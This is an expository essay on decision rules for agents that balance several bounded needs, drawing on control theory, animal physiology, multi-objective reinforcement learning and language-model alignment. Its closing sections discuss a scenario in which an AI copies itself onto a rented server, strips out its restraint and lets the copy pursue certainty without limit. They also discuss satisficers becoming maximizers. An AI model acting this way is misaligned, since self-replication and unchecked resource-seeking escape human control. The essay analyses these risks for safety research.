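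However, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum will never choose some balanced outcomes, whatever the weights. Suppose that dividing effort between two needs wastes one unit, so the agent can choose 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4.5 and 4.5. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more, while the even split scores 4.5. The agent therefore always chooses an extreme, and if a level of zero in either need is fatal, it dies.

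Bounds solve part of the problem. Suppose both needs have a target of 6, and the agent minimizes the weighted shortfall, (6 − a) + 0.9(6 − b), with no credit for exceeding a target. It now stops at 6 for A and gives the other 4 units to B. But the whole 2-unit shortage still falls on B, because a unit of shortfall in A always counts for more than a unit in B.

### Squared deviation from targets

Squaring the deviations spreads the shortage. The agent now minimizes

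(a − 6)² + 0.9(b − 6)²

With b = 10 − a, the penalty is lowest where 6 − a = 0.9(6 − b), which gives about 5.05 units for A and 4.95 for B. Each further unit of shortfall adds more to the penalty than the last, so the agent soon does better by helping whichever need is further behind. Raising B's weight from 0.9 to 1.1 only swaps the two amounts, whereas with the weighted sum, the same change moved all ten units from A to B.

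Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued for penalties of this kind in AI safety. He compares them to regression, where statisticians square the errors so that a line doesn't fit a few data points well and miss the rest badly. Squaring also penalizes overshooting, so too much of something is itself a fault.

How well the penalty protects a need depends on how much the agent can gain by neglecting it. In one version that Pihlakas developed with two colleagues, the agent squares its deviations from safety targets but counts its performance linearly, so a gain of 9 offsets a deviation of 3. For goals with no natural limit, Pihlakas recommends counting performance as the logarithm of one plus the gain. Offsetting the same deviation would then take a gain of about 8,100.

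When an agent minimizes a sum of squared deviations, enough small errors count as much as one large error, whatever the weights. Suppose an agent controls the temperature of several fish tanks, and the fish can survive an error of 1 degree but not of 2. With equal weights, four tanks that are off by 1 degree add up to a penalty of 4, the same as one tank that is off by 2 degrees and full of dead fish. Using fourth powers instead of squares is better, since it would take sixteen tanks to equal the dead one, but it still allows the trade. To rule it out, the designer needs a limit on the error in each tank that applies regardless of the total penalty.

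### Soft maximin

A maximin rule ranks options by their least-satisfied need. In the example, without the weights, it chooses 5 and 5. It would never let one tank run empty to fill the others further, but it also ignores every need except the worst, so it would prefer 5 and 5 to 4.9 and 50.

Maximin also becomes hard to use with many objectives, because almost any action makes at least one of them slightly worse, so doing nothing often comes out best. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas call this decision paralysis in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the cautious rule rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and there is no other usable plan.

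Their main proposal is a compromise between maximin and the sum. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, transform the value x of each objective, then add the results. Their most successful function is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Each additional unit of gain counts for less than the last, and each additional unit of loss counts for more. In the example, x is a need's level minus its target of 6, and the transformation applies to x multiplied by the need's weight. The best split is 5.11 for A and 4.89 for B, almost the same as with squares.

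With the exponential, the relative weight of large and small deviations depends on the scale of measurement. In the units used so far, one deviation of 2 counts as much as 3.7 deviations of 1. If every measurement is three times as large, the same deviations become 6 and 3, and the larger one counts as much as 21 of the smaller. With squares, the ratio is four to one on any scale. Changing the scale can therefore move the exponential rule closer to maximin or further from it, whether or not the designer intends it.

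The function keeps rising slightly as values increase above zero, so it does not treat an objective as bounded. For a need with a target, the designer has to use the negative of the distance from the target as the input, so that the input never exceeds zero.

Smith and colleagues tested the rule in small grid worlds. Agents using it learned faster than agents using a threshold-based rule in three of four tasks and reached the same final performance. In a simple foraging task, it did about as well as an older rule that uses only the exponential. When the researchers added a resource that didn't run down while the agent worked, agents using the new rule collected more of it and gave up very little of the original resource. The purely exponential function levels off quickly, so an agent that already has enough has almost no reason to collect more, which could be an advantage for a bounded objective.

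### Thresholds in order of importance

Another way to avoid weights is to rank the objectives. In thresholded lexicographic order, every objective except the last has a threshold, beyond which improvement brings no further benefit. Tercan and Prabhu define the order by clipping the values of all but the last objective at their thresholds. To compare outcomes u and v, the agent starts with the most important objective and compares min(uᵢ, τᵢ) with min(vᵢ, τᵢ), where τᵢ is the threshold for objective i. It prefers the outcome with the larger value at the first objective where the two differ.

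If A comes first and has a threshold of 6, the agent raises A to 6 and gives B the remaining 4 units, regardless of the weights. The rule is meant to stop the agent from accepting a shortfall in A for any gain in B, but this makes it rigid at the boundary, where the agent would choose 6 for A and 0 for B over 5.99 and 4.01.

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Peter Vamplew and colleagues used this order for agents meant to have few side effects. Their agent first keeps its impact on the world within a threshold and then does its task as well as it can. According to Smith and colleagues, Vamplew's group found that the method could balance the two objectives, but that during learning the agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high.

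Thresholds also make learning harder. The standard algorithm, Q-learning, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring from each state. It relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Suppose two agents are in the same place at noon, and A has reached 6 for one and only 2 for the other. The first should turn to B and the second should continue with A, but an algorithm that uses only their location will choose the same action for both. Tercan and Prabhu show that the Bellman equation does not hold for thresholded orders. They found that existing algorithms fail on a common kind of task, in which the main objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route.

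Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the agent's behavior directly. Each update improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to preserve the more important ones. Skalse et al. (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithms converge to the right behavior when the objectives are in a strict order. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a strict order doesn't let the agent treat all values above a threshold as equal, so the proof does not cover objectives that only need to reach a threshold.

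### Deficits and cues

Researchers who study animal behavior instead began by asking how an animal decides what to do next. In 1976 Richard Sibly and David McFarland described an animal's condition as a point in a space whose axes are variables such as hunger, thirst and temperature. They assumed that the harm from a deficit d grows with its square. If r is the availability of a resource and k is how fast the animal can consume it, consuming it reduces the harm at a rate of 2 × d × r × k. At each moment, the animal does best to choose the activity with the largest d × r × k.

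This is the squared-deviation rule applied one step at a time. It uses only the animal's present deficits and surroundings, so the animal needs no plan for the day. But Sibly and McFarland chose the square for mathematical convenience, so the rule is not evidence that an animal's need grows with the square of its deficit.

McFarland and Emmet Spier later merged r and k into a single "cue" and tried the rule on robots that had to divide their time between working and recharging. A robot worked if its work deficit times its work cue exceeded its energy deficit times its energy cue. When no charging station was in sight, the energy cue was zero, so the robot never looked for one, however low its battery. Spier corrected this with an "ambient cue", a small constant that stands for the chance that a station is somewhere out of view.

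In simulations, Spier and McFarland compared the rule with four alternatives in many environments. It did well in all of them and lost in only one, where the agent couldn't see far and the resources weren't clustered. The rule that beat it there performed about as well in the other environments, so these results don't establish a clear winner.

In the ten-unit example, if the weights serve as cues and the agent spends one unit at a time, it starts with A, since 6 × 1 is more than 6 × 0.9. A's deficit is then 5, so B leads with 5.4 and gets the second unit. The agent keeps alternating and spends 5 units on each objective, changing activity nine times.

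### Approachability

A designer can also define a set of acceptable outcomes and require only that the agent stay within it. Suppose the agent divides 10 units between two needs, and each need may receive anywhere from 3 to 8. Every split from 3 and 7 to 7 and 3 is then acceptable, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

In 1956 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when an agent can guarantee such a result against an opponent. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) states the theorem for a repeated game. In each round, the agent and the opponent choose actions that together produce a payoff with several components, such as one for each need. The opponent can represent bad weather or any other disturbance. A set of payoffs is approachable if the agent can make the distance between its average payoff and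 the set shrink to zero, whatever the opponent does.

The theorem applies to closed convex sets, which include their own edges and the line segment between any two of their points. A half-space is everything on one side of a straight line, or of a plane in higher dimensions. Blackwell proved that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for every half-space containing it, the agent has a way of acting, possibly at random, whose expected payoff falls in that half-space whatever the opponent does. Each half-space sets a minimum for one weighted sum of the payoffs, so the theorem breaks a problem about many needs into problems that each involve a single score.

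Suppose the agent gives all ten units to one need each day, and the opponent then takes two units from either need. The agent wants both needs to average at least 3 a day. For any two weights that add up to 1, it can give its ten units to the need with the larger weight. The opponent's best reply is to take two units from that same need, which leaves a weighted total of 8 times the larger weight. The larger weight is at least a half, so the total is at least 4, and the agent passes every test for an average of 3. It would fail for an average of 5, because with equal weights it can guarantee only 4.

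Blackwell's proof also provides a strategy. The agent finds the point in the set nearest to its current average and chooses the action that pushes the average most strongly toward that point. In this example, it serves whichever need has the average furthest below 3. The upper bound on the average's distance from the set shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

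The theorem's main limitation for a regulator is that it concerns averages. Water that is 15 degrees on half the days and 35 on the rest averages the ideal 25, but the fish would die. Approachability suits quantities for which later gains can offset a bad day, such as a monthly budget or a store of fat.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that neural networks don't meet. As Paxton explains, Blackwell's strategy needs a convex target set and an exact best response in each round. Developers adjust a neural network in small steps toward a better policy, using a learned and imperfect estimate of value. The result may not be the best response, so the convergence proof doesn't apply. Extending the proof to such systems is an open problem.

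### Viability kernels

For a variable that must never leave its range, the relevant theory comes from the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, who set it out in *Viability Theory* (1991). Let K be the set of all states that respect every limit. The viability kernel of K contains the states from which the system can stay in K forever:

Viab(K) = {x₀ in K : some course of action keeps x(t) in K for all t ≥ 0}

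Here x₀ is the starting state and x(t) is the state at time t. A state can be inside every limit but outside the kernel if it is too late to prevent a violation.

Suppose A and B are now stores that lose 4 and 5 units a day. The agent can refill only one of them each day, with up to ten units, and neither may fall below 0 or rise above 20. At 3 and 3, both stores are within their limits, but whichever the agent refills, the other runs out. If either store can last the day, the agent can refill the other and keep alternating indefinitely. The kernel is therefore every permitted state except those with A below 4 and B below 5.

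An agent with its stores at 7 and 9 can safely refill either one, but it can't safely take a day off. If it does, the stores end the day at 3 and 4. No limit has been broken yet, but the agent can no longer avoid breaking one the next day. A rule that checks only for present violations would give no warning of this.

This kernel isn't convex, so it can't be the target in Blackwell's theorem. Stores of 4 and 0 are viable, and so are stores of 0 and 5, but the halfway point, 2 and 2.5, is not.

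To find a kernel, the designer must know how every action changes the state and how large the drains can become. The computation also grows very quickly with the number of variables, so exact kernels are practical only for small systems. The kernel does not determine which viable action to take, so the agent needs a second rule, such as choosing the viable action that minimizes squared deviations.

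In Schulkin's volume on allostasis, Michael Power made the related argument that physiological regulation serves viability rather than stability. An organism can stay viable by keeping a variable steady or by changing it. A nursing mammal draws calcium from her bones to make milk. This keeps her young alive, and she can usually rebuild the bone after weaning, but it would count as a failure of regulation if the goal were stability.

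Aubin's mathematics fits this view better than a fixed set point does, because it allows any path that stays within the limits. McFarland's space of needs also has a boundary beyond which the animal dies. But viability in Aubin's sense requires a system to stay within its limits forever, whereas natural selection favors animals that leave descendants. A Pacific salmon stops eating, spawns and dies, which is an evolutionary success even though the fish completely fails to stay in the viability kernel. Power's argument supports judging a regulator by what its variables allow it to do, but physiologists have not shown that the body computes anything like a kernel.

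### Targets that are out of reach or drifting

Two targets of 6 require 12 units, so an agent with ten cannot meet both. The rules distribute the shortage as follows:

| Rule | A | B | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | 0 | Weights |
| Weighted shortfall | 6 | 4 | Weights and targets |
| Squared deviation | 5.05 | 4.95 | Weights and targets |
| Soft maximin | 5.11 | 4.89 | Scales and zero points |
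| Thresholded order | 6 | 4 | Ranking and thresholds |
| Deficit and cue | 5 | 5 | Targets and how to measure cues |

Sharing the shortage makes sense if A and B can both tolerate a small shortfall. If supplying B with less than 5 is useless, it is better to satisfy one need fully and abandon the other. The body seems to do some of both, since most organs receive less blood during exercise while the brain's oxygen supply stays almost constant.

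Set-based methods give no split when the limits conflict, but the conflict shows in advance because Blackwell's test fails or the viability kernel is empty. In the example with two stores, this would happen if B's drain rose from 5 to 7, because the stores would then need 11 units a day. Tercan and Prabhu describe a way to find which limits an agent can keep. The designer checks whether the agent can satisfy the most important limit alone, then adds the others in order until no behavior satisfies them all.

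An acceptable result can be defined by a threshold or by slack. A threshold for a trip might be 30 minutes, while slack might allow 20 percent more than the fastest possible time. A slack standard can always be met, because it depends on what is possible. The drawback is that the standard falls when conditions get worse. If every road is blocked, a three-hour trip may count as a success.

A target that drifts by mistake does different damage under each rule. Suppose A's target rises from 6 to 12. Under squared deviation, each unit of drift moves about half a unit of effort, so the split becomes 8.21 for A and 1.79 for B. Under the thresholded order, B loses a full unit for each unit of drift and has nothing left once A's target reaches 10, but an error in B's target would not affect A at all. A designer who ranks objectives should therefore be most careful about the targets at the top, and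 should probably reserve the top rank for limits that nobody expects to move.

### Switching between needs

The nine changes of activity under the deficit-and-cue rule matter because changing takes effort. An animal has to walk from the food to the water, and a robot has to leave its work to find a charger. If each change wasted half a unit of effort, the agent would waste 4.5 of its ten units.

Engineers usually reduce frequent switching with a margin. The agent keeps working on one need until the other is more urgent by some fixed amount, where urgency is the deficit times the cue. With a margin of 2, it spends three units on A, five on B and two more on A. It still ends at 5 and 5, but changes activity twice instead of nine times.

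The margin also makes the agent slower to respond. It doesn't attend to B until it finishes with A, which could be dangerous if B is falling quickly. *Improved animal like maintenance of homeostatic goals via flexible latching* studies how simulated animals should choose between such goals. "Latching" means persisting with a chosen goal. Flexible latching lets the agent reconsider when something interrupts it, so an animal chased from its food by another doesn't have to go back and finish eating.

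The other rules can cause switching too. If A drains steadily, an agent with a thresholded order will return to it each time it falls slightly below 6. Under a weighted sum, the agent never alternates while the weights stay the same, but it can move all its effort back and forth if they are nearly equal and keep changing slightly. The margin has to be small compared with the safe range, so a need with a narrow range may have to interrupt the others immediately.

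### Who chooses the scales

Every rule that adds up several needs must convert them into a common unit. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* points out that weighted sums depend on precise weights, which people rarely know in advance and find hard to justify. Squaring the deviations does not remove this problem. A tank that is 1 degree Celsius too warm has a squared deviation of 1, but the same error in Fahrenheit is 1.8 degrees, which squares to 3.24. Switching to Fahrenheit would more than triple the importance of temperature relative to oxygen.

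In their workshop paper, Smith and colleagues tested how much such changes matter. In one task, an agent has to push a box out of its way. The quick method traps the box in a corner for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. The agent receives one reward for performance and another, called alignment, that penalizes lasting changes. The researchers multiplied one reward or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100 and kept a separate, unchanged measure of how well the agent really did. These are some of the average scores over 5,000 training episodes:

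| Change of scale | Squared penalty | Soft maximin | Thresholded order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15.35 | 11.06 | 10.91 |
| Performance × 100 | −15.17 | 10.86 | 9.90 |
| Performance × 0.01 | 11.09 | 10.54 | 10.75 |
| Alignment × 100 | 11.14 | 2.97 | 10.67 |
| Alignment × 0.01 | −14.77 | −15.22 | −14.76 |

The squared penalty did badly on the original scale but very well once alignment counted for more, so its failure came from the scale as much as from the formula. Soft maximin still worked when performance was scaled up a hundredfold, because the logarithm compresses large gains. It failed when alignment was scaled down by the same factor, even though a plain weighted sum would treat the two changes alike. The exponential turns a harm of 5 into a penalty of 147, but leaves a harm of 0.05 at about 0.05. The thresholded rule also failed when alignment was scaled down, probably because the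 threshold stayed the same while the harms shrank below it.

Even the unchanged measure used a weighting that the researchers call arbitrary. It added performance and alignment, counting one unit of alignment as 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the task.

They suggest rescaling each objective automatically so that its typical distance from zero is 1. This would remove differences in scale that come only from how the objectives are measured, but an agent that kept updating its scales would come to treat chronic problems as normal, like the oxygen alarm that compared each reading with a recent average. The designer can avoid this by holding the scales constant after a trial period, or by dividing each deviation by the largest one known to be harmless.

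Limits are usually easier to justify than weights because people can observe what happens beyond them. Cannon could set limits for blood sugar from the effects of crossing them, but he could not have found by similar observation how many units of blood sugar are worth one degree of body temperature. Designers have to defend the trade-offs they build into an agent, which no one had to do for the trade-offs that natural selection set in the body. It seems reasonable for experts to set the limits and for users to choose weights within them.

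### Rules in language model training

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to maximize the reward model's score. In its standard form, the method uses only this one score and sets no level at which the score is high enough.

When researchers use separate rewards for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, they usually combine them in a weighted sum. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods mostly rely on weights that stay fixed during training. It adds a second network that chooses the weights for each prompt and learns alongside the model being trained, but the score is still a weighted sum.

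Their method also sets the weights differently from homeostasis. The second network learns partly from reference weights that are larger for qualities on which the answer already scores well. If the setting that controls how sharply the weights differ is 1, an answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gives reference weights of 0.73 and 0.27. These weights describe the balance the answer struck, whereas a deficit rule would give more weight to whatever was lacking.

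Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, object to reducing all objectives to one score. They leave the trained model unchanged and steer it while it writes. Each objective acts as a player in a game and offers incentives for some of the possible next words. An objective's incentive cannot exceed its reward multiplied by a weight the user sets, so no objective can exert unlimited influence.

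This is closer to a weighted sum than it first appears. Chen and colleagues prove that the outcome of the game maximizes the user's weighted sum minus two penalties, one for moving away from the original model and one for making any candidate word far less likely than it was. The penalties limit how the model changes, but they don't bound any objective.

Set-based training is also at the research stage, and Paxton notes that widely used training systems do not use it. Paxton describes work from 2024 and 2025 that treats the rewards as a vector and moves the model toward a target set, as in Blackwell's strategy. The target is the set of best available trade-offs, which is often not convex, rather than a range of acceptable values.

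Answer length would be a good first test of a bounded objective in a language model, since an answer can be too long or too short. A developer could penalize the squared difference between an answer's length and a suitable length, then compare the result with a model trained on a weighted sum. But the suitable length depends on the question, so someone would still have to decide how the target should change with it.

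## Whether a regulating agent still maximizes something

Most of the rules for balancing several needs still have the agent pick the action with the best total score, even when every need has a target. Such an agent is still a maximizer, so some of the usual dangers of maximizing may apply. Whether they do depends on what the score counts and how the agent uses it.

### Reward as a fall in deviation

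In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) aim to combine two theories of animal behavior. Reinforcement learning describes an animal as collecting reward but doesn't explain what makes anything rewarding. In theories of homeostasis, the animal corrects physiological deviations, but a command such as "go eat" doesn't explain how it learns to find food in a changing world.

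They treat the animal's internal state as a point in a space with one axis for each regulated variable. The distance from that point to the set point is the drive, D, and the reward at each step is the fall in drive:

r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

Food rewards a hungry animal because it brings the animal closer to its set point, and the same food punishes an animal that has already had enough. The animal maximizes its total reward, but discounts later rewards by a factor g for every step of delay. With g = 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for 90 percent as much. The total is

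[D(0) − D(1)] + g[D(1) − D(2)] + g²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

Every deviation after the first appears twice. The first bracket subtracts D(1) in full, and the second adds back g times D(1), which leaves −(1 − g)D(1). In the same way, D(2) leaves −(1 − g)gD(2). Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D(0) − (1 − g) × [D(1) + gD(2) + g²D(3) + …]

The animal can't change its starting deviation, D(0), and 1 − g is positive. The behavior that maximizes reward is therefore also the behavior that regulates best, in the sense of having the smallest discounted sum of deviations.

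Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. It also holds for an agent that runs forever, as long as its deviation stays bounded. If the agent stops at a fixed time while away from the set point, no later term adds the last deviation back, so that deviation counts 1/(1 − g) times as much as it would in the discounted sum, or ten times as much when g = 0.9.

In the original model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its set point can stay there without doing anything. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) removed this simplification in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. Their agent's internal state drifts all the time, as a body's does, so the agent must keep acting to stay near its set point. They found that the equivalence still holds in continuous time, so the agent is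 still a maximizer.

### When later rewards count in full

If g is 1, every deviation between the first and the last cancels out, and the total reward is D(0) minus the final deviation. The route no longer matters. Suppose the water in a fish tank is 4 degrees from its target. One agent corrects it at the next step and keeps it there. Another lets the deviation rise to 10 degrees for two steps and then corrects it. Their total rewards are:

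| Deviation at each step | g = 1 | g = 0.99 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 10, 10, 0 | 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Without discounting, the second agent scores as well as the first, even though it has probably killed the fish. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable, and offer this as a reason discounting evolved.

The conclusion depends on the definition of reward. If the agent received a penalty equal to D at each step, the two routes would score 0 and −20 even without discounting. An agent needs to discount only if its reward is the change in deviation. The equivalence is exact if each step of delay reduces the reward by the same proportion. With hyperbolic discounting, where a reward's value falls steeply at first and slowly later, the agent still minimizes a weighted sum of deviations, but the weights differ from the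 ones it applies to rewards.

In the middle column, the fatal detour loses only 0.2 points when g = 0.99. If the agent could gain 1 point elsewhere by taking the detour, perhaps by saving electricity, it would take it at g = 0.99 but not at g = 0.9. Rewarding an agent for reducing deviations therefore protects a variable less as the agent becomes more patient, unless the designer raises the weight to match.

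Adding a bonus to a bounded objective can also move its target. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by giving very tasty food an extra reward T that doesn't depend on need. If the drive is the square of the deviation and each portion adds K units of energy, the animal behaves as if its set point were higher by T/(2K). With a bonus of 8, the set point effectively rises by 2 if portions are 2 units and by 4 if they are 1 unit. The animal still stops eating eventually, but at too high a level. An agent that earned a small reward for every action it completed would probably overshoot in the same way.

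### Prediction as a way to maximize

Keramati and Gutkin's simulations suggest that this equivalence still holds for allostasis, even though allostasis works by prediction instead of error correction. In one simulation, a cue comes an hour before a dose of alcohol that lowers body temperature, and the agent can either start warming itself at the cue or do nothing. Warming early leads to smaller deviations over the following day, so the agent, which maximizes a single score, learns to act before any error appears. It also overheats on the first trial in which the cue comes without the alcohol, as rats did in the experiment that the simulation imitates.

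A later paper in the same line of work, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, combines bodily needs with neural networks, and its agent still maximizes the expected discounted sum of future rewards.

Replacing reward with surprise, as active inference does, does not help either. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of being in a given state. If an animal's probability of being in a state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is its drive, then its surprise equals its drive plus a constant, and minimizing one minimizes the other. Keramati and Gutkin propose this equivalence. Since a theorist can choose the probabilities to match any drive, the proposal shows that both vocabularies can describe the same agent, but not that either describes an animal.

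### Three meanings of "maximize"

People who disagree about whether regulation is an alternative to maximization are often using the word differently.

A healthy body does not maximize its blood sugar or temperature, and bounded objectives remove an agent's incentive to maximize the variables it regulates.

An agent might instead maximize a combined score, a single number calculated from all its variables. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals do this, although each of their variables has a set point.

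Finally, an agent might come from a process that selects for one thing, whatever the agent itself calculates. In Schulkin's volume, Sterling says that the goal of regulation is fitness under natural selection. His claim is about how bodies evolved, and it leaves open whether anything in a body calculates a score.

Bounded objectives rule out only the first of these possibilities. Most of the safety arguments about maximizers concern the combined score.

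### What biology can show about a combined score

It is too easy to describe a system as maximizing a score, because an observer can always invent one that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. The fish tank with an unconnected heater and cooler shows how natural such a description can look. The water always moves toward the temperature T that minimizes

U(T) = ½(T − E)² + 2·max(0, 24 − T)² + 2·max(0, T − 26)²

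where E is the room temperature. In a 15-degree room the minimum is at 22.2 degrees, which is where the water settles. Keramati and Gutkin use this kind of rewriting to argue that set points and balance points are equivalent, since the balance point is the minimum of some such function.

The tank can correctly be described as minimizing U, but that description leaves out a difference that matters for safety. If someone unplugs the heater, the water cools, and nothing in the tank looks for another way to lower U. An agent that compared actions by their predicted effect on U might switch on a lamp, close a window or keep people away from the plug. A useful test of whether a system pursues a combined score is therefore to block its usual way of reaching a result and see whether it finds another.

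Animals pass this test for some needs, as George Collier's rats did by rearranging their meals. Needs also interact as they would if they entered one score. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as

D = (Σ |deviation|ⁿ)^(1/m)

with n greater than m and m greater than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, an animal that is 2 units short of food and not thirsty gains 3 points of reward from eating one unit. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same food is worth only 0.8, because thirst now makes up most of the drive. This agrees with findings that hunger inhibits sexual behavior and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But separate circuits that inhibited each other could produce the same results without any total.

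The evidence from temperature regulation is less favorable to a combined score. Carlisle and Ingram's pigs heated and cooled their bodies at the same time, which would not help a system minimize one total deviation. The separate loops may still behave much like a system that minimizes a single score in ordinary conditions, where such conflicts are rare.

An animal may also pursue an estimate of its needs instead of the needs themselves. In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs, even though both relieved thirst. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that the brain estimates the value of a drink from its taste and feel, before the water reaches the blood. Saccharin, which contains no energy, would then be attractive because it tastes like something that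 reduces a deficit. In their theory, reward seeking keeps the body stable only if these estimates are right on average.

Biologists can therefore show that some needs compete in a fairly orderly way and that animals find flexible routes to satisfy some of them, but they haven't shown that any animal adds up all its needs. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts that an animal will prefer to have a deficit reduced and then restored rather than increased and then reduced, even if both sequences leave it where it started. Giving animals this choice repeatedly, across several needs, could reveal whether the same discounted score accounts for all their choices.

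### Natural selection and bounded needs

Sterling's appeal to fitness could suggest that the body is a maximizer. He points out that life does not generally require constancy, since some bacteria thrive at 100 °C. Even mammalian brain tissue can work for hours at room temperature, though a nerve cell loses about half its sensitivity for each 10 degrees of cooling. On his account, mammals keep their brains at 37 °C because a fast animal has to think fast, and performing well helps it reproduce.

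Selection also has no fixed level of success that is enough. An animal that escapes predators as often as its ancestors did can still be outcompeted by rivals that escape more often. The body's bounded needs therefore evolved through a process that always favors leaving more descendants.

Animals evolved hunger, fear and affection, which usually led to reproduction in the conditions their ancestors lived in. They didn't evolve to calculate their number of descendants and maximize it. People, for example, use contraception and eat sweet food that does nothing for their health. Keramati and Gutkin accept that survival is itself a means to reproduction. They also accept that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young, a behavior their theory doesn't cover.

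Training that always favors higher scores can in principle produce an artificial agent with limited wants, since evolution produced many such organisms. But a designer who trains an agent to stay within bounds can't assume that this has become the agent's goal. The agent may have learned a different goal that happened to keep it within those bounds during training.

### From 0.99 to 0.999

The main objection to bounded objectives as a safety measure is that an agent uncertain of success can always gain by becoming more certain. Suppose an agent must have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. It can never be certain of the count, or that nobody will disturb the bin. If its chance of success is 0.99, it can raise its expected score by 0.009 by increasing that chance to 0.999, by another 0.0009 by increasing it to 0.9999, and so on. The gains shrink but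 never reach zero. An agent that maximizes its expected score would therefore count the paperclips again, install cameras and eventually build a fortress around the bin, unless something else in its score discouraged this.

Pihlakas and a co-author who uses the name Three Laws argue in a January 2025 post, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, that having several bounded objectives would discourage an agent from maximizing any one of them. Once one need is nearly satisfied, the agent does better by turning to another than by perfecting the first, and it can rest when all its needs are close to their targets. They apply this to safety as well, since an agent with an unlimited need to be certain it had done no harm might use all its resources on checking.

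A reader replied that such an agent might create a less restrained one. The reader imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is lazy, finding every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It doesn't bother to build a fortress, but it can rent a server, copy its own program and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy then works without rest to raise the probability that the bin holds exactly 100 paperclips, and the original gains a little for almost no effort. The reader compared this to a person who can't concentrate well enough to keep a desk job and takes a stimulant to get out of debt. Having other objectives doesn't prevent this, because the original can pursue them while its copy builds the fortress.

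*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, extends the argument to agents that don't especially dislike work. If building a hard-working helper is about as easy as doing the job, an agent that only wants the job done might choose either. The page also predicts that training an AI to be lazy would create only a surface habit, which would wear off as the AI became more capable. It argues that a plan to push the world in some direction has a simpler structure than a plan to push a little, never too hard, and never through anyone else. The prediction rests on general principles, and the page reports no experiment that tests it.

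### Pihlakas's reply

Pihlakas agreed that the scenario was plausible. He said that understanding homeostasis is one of several properties a safe agent needs and wasn't meant to be sufficient. He also made some specific objections:

- Launching a helper is not free, because the original agent remains responsible for what the helper does and people would hold it to account.
- A properly built helper would recognize diminishing returns, and would stop strengthening the walls when other objectives needed attention.
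- The helper should respect the original's other needs, and the original might consider the side effects before launching it.
- An order for 100 paperclips is normally complete when the customer collects them, so nothing has to guard the bin forever.

A designer can give an agent fewer chances to improve its odds of success by assigning it a task that ends instead of a condition it has to maintain indefinitely. This doesn't remove the problem, since the agent can still seek greater certainty that it will finish.

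A numerical example illustrates the dispute over whether the lazy agent must count a helper's effort. Suppose each extra nine in the probability takes the agent 0.001 points of effort. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 gains 0.009, which is more than the effort, but the next nine gains only 0.0009, so the agent stops. If launching a helper takes 0.0005 points and the helper reaches 0.999999, the agent gains 0.000999 and comes out ahead. If the agent also had to count the helper's effort at the same rate, the three extra nines would take another 0.003 points and the helper wouldn't be worth launching.

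So the reply works if the agent's score includes everything its helpers do. Pihlakas doesn't say how to define this, so the designer would have to decide whether a hired person, a program the agent improved, or an idea it gave to somebody else counts as a helper. Legal responsibility restrains an agent only if it cares about the consequences and expects people to notice. Assuming that the helper is properly built also leaves out the difficult case, in which an agent chooses a helper based on how well it serves the agent's own score.

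Another reader thought Pihlakas's approach suited agents with roughly human intelligence and speed that can't make many copies of themselves. This limit seems sensible. Bounded needs make most people fairly safe to be around partly because people can't easily build tireless servants, but a program may be able to.

### Designs that stop short of the maximum

Several researchers have tried to remove the incentive by changing how the agent chooses. Suppose an agent has to keep the water in a fish tank within its safe range for a week, and can choose among four plans:

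| Plan | Chance of success | How often a careful person would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tank alone | 90% | 50% |
| Check it twice a day | 99% | 40% |
| Install a spare heater | 99.5% | 9.9% |
| Launch a tireless copy of the agent | 99.99% | 0.1% |

A maximizer launches the copy. A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any option that is good enough. If the threshold is 99 percent, three of the four plans qualify, including the copy. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that nothing in a satisficer's rule stops it from turning itself into a maximizer, and it may do so if that is an easy way to reach its threshold. The rule also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent picks, so the agent's safety depends on whatever else determines that choice.

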